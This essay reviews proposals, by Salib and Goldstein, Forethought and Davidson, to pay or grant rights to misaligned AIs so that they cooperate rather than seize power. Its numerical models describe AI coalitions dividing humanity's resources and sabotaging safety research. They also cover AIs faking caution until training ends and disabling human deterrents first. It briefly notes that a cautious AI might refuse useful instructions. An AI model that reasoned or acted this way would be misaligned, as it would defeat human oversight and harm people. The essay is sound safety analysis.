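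Even then, peace depends on trust, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to an AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 15,000, that threshold rises to about 91%. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while humans could still exploit AIs safely. Because humans would be giving up an advantage, this would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

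Developers would have less reason to build AIs that could refuse to work for them. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib suggests that an AI could owe its developer a share of its earnings, up to a limit.

### Rights for many AIs

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They think this may be accurate at first, when all the AIs may be copies with identical goals. If AIs have separate goals, giving them rights could make them either more or less likely to cooperate to divide humanity's resources.

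Property would give each AI something to lose if other AIs overthrew the system that protects that property. It would also give humans something to confiscate. But AIs with bank accounts could pay each other, and some of the pacts they might make against reward rules work only if one AI can compensate another. AIs would also learn from years of lawful trade which partners keep their word.

AIs have less to lose by seizing human resources if much of their income comes from trading with each other. Suppose A earns 3 units a year from trade with humans and 3 from trade with B, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Each source of income is worth 30 units today, so staying honest is worth 60. If A and B seize the 100 units, A gets 50 and can go on trading with B. With a 0.8 chance of success, joining is worth 0.8 × (50 + 30) = 64, even if failure leaves A with nothing. If A earned all 6 units from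 humans and would lose that trade, joining would be worth only 0.8 × 50 = 40. AI rights protect humans to the extent that AIs depend on humans, and a thriving economy among AIs could weaken that dependence.

AIs that attacked humans might still be able to trade with them. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an attack ends all trade, but a coalition of AIs could take people's property and then hire them, probably for lower pay than before.

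Salib and Goldstein recognise part of this danger. They would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their affairs private, and they warn that easy coordination among copies could remove the incentive to behave.

### AIs that value extra resources less

Developers could try to build AIs that would stay within human institutions for less pay. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs to value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

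In the running example, each AI gets 50 units if the seizure succeeds. The table shows how much A would accept to stay out of it.

| Chance of success | If A is risk-neutral | If x units are worth √x to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 |

If the plot has a 0.2 chance of success, for instance, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × √50, or about 1.41, for the risk-averse AI, the same as 2 units for certain. Risk aversion reduces the payment needed by four-fifths in this case, but by only a fifth if the chance of success is 0.8.

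The square root also has no upper limit, so a large enough prize could still tempt the AI. If A's share were 5,000 units instead of 50, it would want 200 units to abstain even at a 0.2 chance, which is twice what humans own. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore recommends a utility function with a ceiling, such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with $500 is already more than 99% of the way to the ceiling. Suppose it thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing it unlimited wealth, and that humans are 51% likely to pay what they promise. It will then cooperate for $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts the future by 10% a year.

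More generally, if a rebellion would succeed with probability p and the AI believes with probability c that humans will pay, a payment of x dollars is enough if

c × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p.

Some payment meets this condition whenever c is greater than p, so the AI's decision depends much more on which outcome is more likely than on which is larger.

B could then no longer win A back by raising A's share from 50 units to 55, because A would gain very little from the extra 5. Copies that share a goal would also be easier to buy off, because an AI near its ceiling gains almost nothing from its partner's share.

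But humans could not outbid B either if A trusted B more. In the running example, the seizure succeeds with probability 0.8 if B sticks to the plan. If A is certain that B will, it must be more than 80% sure that humans will pay before it prefers their offer. If A thinks there is only an even chance that B will, the probability of success falls to 40%, and A needs to be only a little over 40% sure that humans will pay.

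A coalition could also insure its members against failure. Suppose twenty AIs can each attempt a separate takeover with a 10% chance of success, and they agree that any winner will share with the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Before the pact, being 11% sure of payment would have been enough to keep an AI honest, but now it would have to be more than 88% sure. The pact requires a binding promise to share and independent attempts. Independence is doubtful, since the first failure would put humans on guard.

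### Whether training could produce such AIs

Developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that it behaved the same way when the stakes were enormous. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It cites early experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which language models learned to be cautious at low stakes, and their caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The models were only choosing between gambles described to them, so the results are weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it could gain real power.

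An AI that already had grand ambitions could pretend to be cautious until training ended. The aim is to instil risk aversion before an AI understands its situation well enough to pretend. According to the essay, this is plausible because risk aversion is simple to learn. In one experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles.

A fairly wide range of risk aversion would also work. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than the one above would need to be paid about $3.94 million in the same situation, or roughly $1,000 a day, which a very capable AI might well earn. An AI that is too risk-averse, however, may prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of $394. A cautious AI might also refuse useful instructions that slightly raised the risk of a catastrophe. Payment also wouldn't restrain an AI so powerful that it is more confident of winning than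 of being paid.

### Paying early AIs to resist later ones

The first misaligned AIs may be too weak to take over but able to help their successors do it, for example by sabotaging safety research. In *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, Davidson (2023) proposes compensating such AIs. An AI that admits to being misaligned would promptly receive something harmless, such as time on a secure computer. AIs that had helped humans when sabotage would have made a takeover more likely would receive much more later, once humans had solved alignment and could easily check which AIs had helped.

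Developers can penalise sabotage in training only if they detect it. Delayed payment could help when they can't judge an AI's work at the time, because they could assess and reward it years later.

Let C be the value to the AI of this compensation and T the value to it of a takeover by other AIs. Humans win with probability P if it helps them, and sabotage would lower that by x. Davidson's condition for helping simplifies to

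C × P > T × x.

Suppose a takeover is worth 50 units to the AI, P is 0.7 and x is 0.02. Compensation of about 1.4 units is then enough. A single early AI may need little compensation because it can do so little to change the outcome. But if it reasons that many others like it will make the same choice, it may treat x as much larger and so need more.

Davidson would also reduce T by making each generation of AIs start training with different goals from the last. Developers might do this by varying a model's architecture, the order of its training data or the random numbers that set its initial parameters. They would still try to give every generation humans' own final goals. If that failed, the AIs would at least be misaligned in different ways, and an early one would have less reason to help a later one take over. If T were 0, any payment the early AI believed it would receive would be enough.

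If an early AI and its successor have different goals, the early AI has no reason to help for free, but the successor could still offer it a deal. In the example, if T is 0 but the early AI expects later AIs to reward its sabotage with 10 units, humans have to offer more than about 4.6. It's also unclear whether developers can easily vary goals. Davidson notes that the task might determine an AI's goals regardless of how it's trained. AIs that help train their successors might also find ways to pass on their own goals.

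### Whether AIs could believe the promise

Many people who doubt that an AI could trust humans think it could easily trust other AIs. Davidson finds these views hard to reconcile, at least for AIs of roughly human ability. Humans can make their offer openly and point to evidence that they will honour it. An AI that doesn't exist yet has promised nothing, and its predecessors can't know how it will reason or whether it will see any reason to pay them.

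He is less hopeful about cases where several AIs are already more capable than humans and could take over together. If they could negotiate in secret and prove their intentions to one another, humans would no longer be the only ones who could make them a believable offer.

All the proposals include ways to make human promises more credible. Davidson suggests public commitments, a dedicated fund and prompt payment of the first AIs to come forward. *Risk-Averse AIs* adds a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests, and channels in which developers never make false offers. Small payments are also more credible than a large share of the future, because humans have much less to gain by withholding them and can build a record of paying by making them repeatedly.

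But humans control nearly everything an AI reads, so they could fabricate that record too. Researchers also have good reasons to make fake offers when testing how AIs behave, and each fake offer makes real ones harder to recognise. The largest rewards would come after AI had transformed society, when the people who made the promise might no longer be in charge.

Legal rights seem more secure than a company's promise, but legislatures can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that people would probably unite to withdraw AI rights if some AIs did something frightening enough. An innocent AI could therefore lose its rights because of another AI's crime. This would give it a reason to report plots early, but also to join one that it expected to go ahead anyway.

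### Honest AIs and dangerous ones

Humans can't tell which AIs would have behaved without payment, so they have to pay them all. Suppose several AIs work for humans, and any two of them could try to seize humans' 100 units, with a 0.2 chance of success. If humans do nothing, they expect to lose 20 units. If each AI requires 10 units, paying more than two costs more than the expected loss. If each accepts 2 units, humans can pay up to ten without exceeding it.

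Paying aligned AIs need not be a waste. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that they would probably spend the money on things humans value, and that humans may owe AIs wages anyway if AIs have interests that matter morally. Paying AIs to admit that they are misaligned is harder to justify on these grounds, because an aligned AI could confess falsely for the money. Davidson points out that developers can't solve this by rewarding confessions in training, since that would teach every model to confess.

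Payments could also encourage threats. In the table above, A wants 30 units more when the seizure's chance of success is 0.8 than when it is 0.2, whether or not it is risk-averse. If humans paid each AI just enough to keep it loyal, an AI could raise its income by becoming or appearing more dangerous. A flat wage avoids this, but it has to be high enough for the most dangerous AI. That is affordable if AIs have the recommended utility function, because a flat $500 is then enough for any AI whose chance of a successful rebellion is below about 99% of its confidence in being paid.

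An AI might also save its wages and use them to prepare an attack. *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that a few cents a day would add little to the power of AIs that already run companies and advise governments. It compares the payments to a dictator's gifts of expensive wine to his generals. Property rights set no such limit on an AI's wealth. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had not yet done harm.

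### When AIs no longer need human partners

Assadi's argument for property rights is supposed to work even if humans produce nothing, but Salib and Goldstein's requires AIs to keep wanting something that humans sell. They accept that AIs will probably become better than humans at every useful task, but appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that trade depends on what each side gives up to do a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying a slower accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in earnings. Similarly, an AI might hire people to maintain its servers to free its computing power for something it valued more.

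Whether an AI gains more by hiring people or by taking their resources depends on which resource it lacks. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips gains by hiring humans. But people do need energy, and an AI short of energy could do better by taking the power supply and letting them starve. A more capable AI loses more by doing minor jobs itself, which gives it more reason to hire people, but it may also find ways to do without them.

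Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Filan points out that AIs might pay people less than they need to survive, or find that explaining a job takes longer than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen.

The prospect of trade ending could cause conflict long before trade ended. If both sides knew the date after which humans would have nothing to offer, each would expect an attack then, and by Nash's argument about a known last round, they would fight now instead. Salib accepts this, and says his argument for trade requires both sides to see a real possibility of trading indefinitely. He hopes that laws agreed in the meantime could slow AI progress enough to keep that possibility open.

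Humans could also make a seizure less profitable. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over, which would hurt the AIs more than people. If humans could destroy half of the 100 units as they lost them, A and B would each expect 20 units from the seizure instead of 40. This deterrent doesn't depend on the value of human labour, but AIs planning a seizure would have a strong reason to disable it first.
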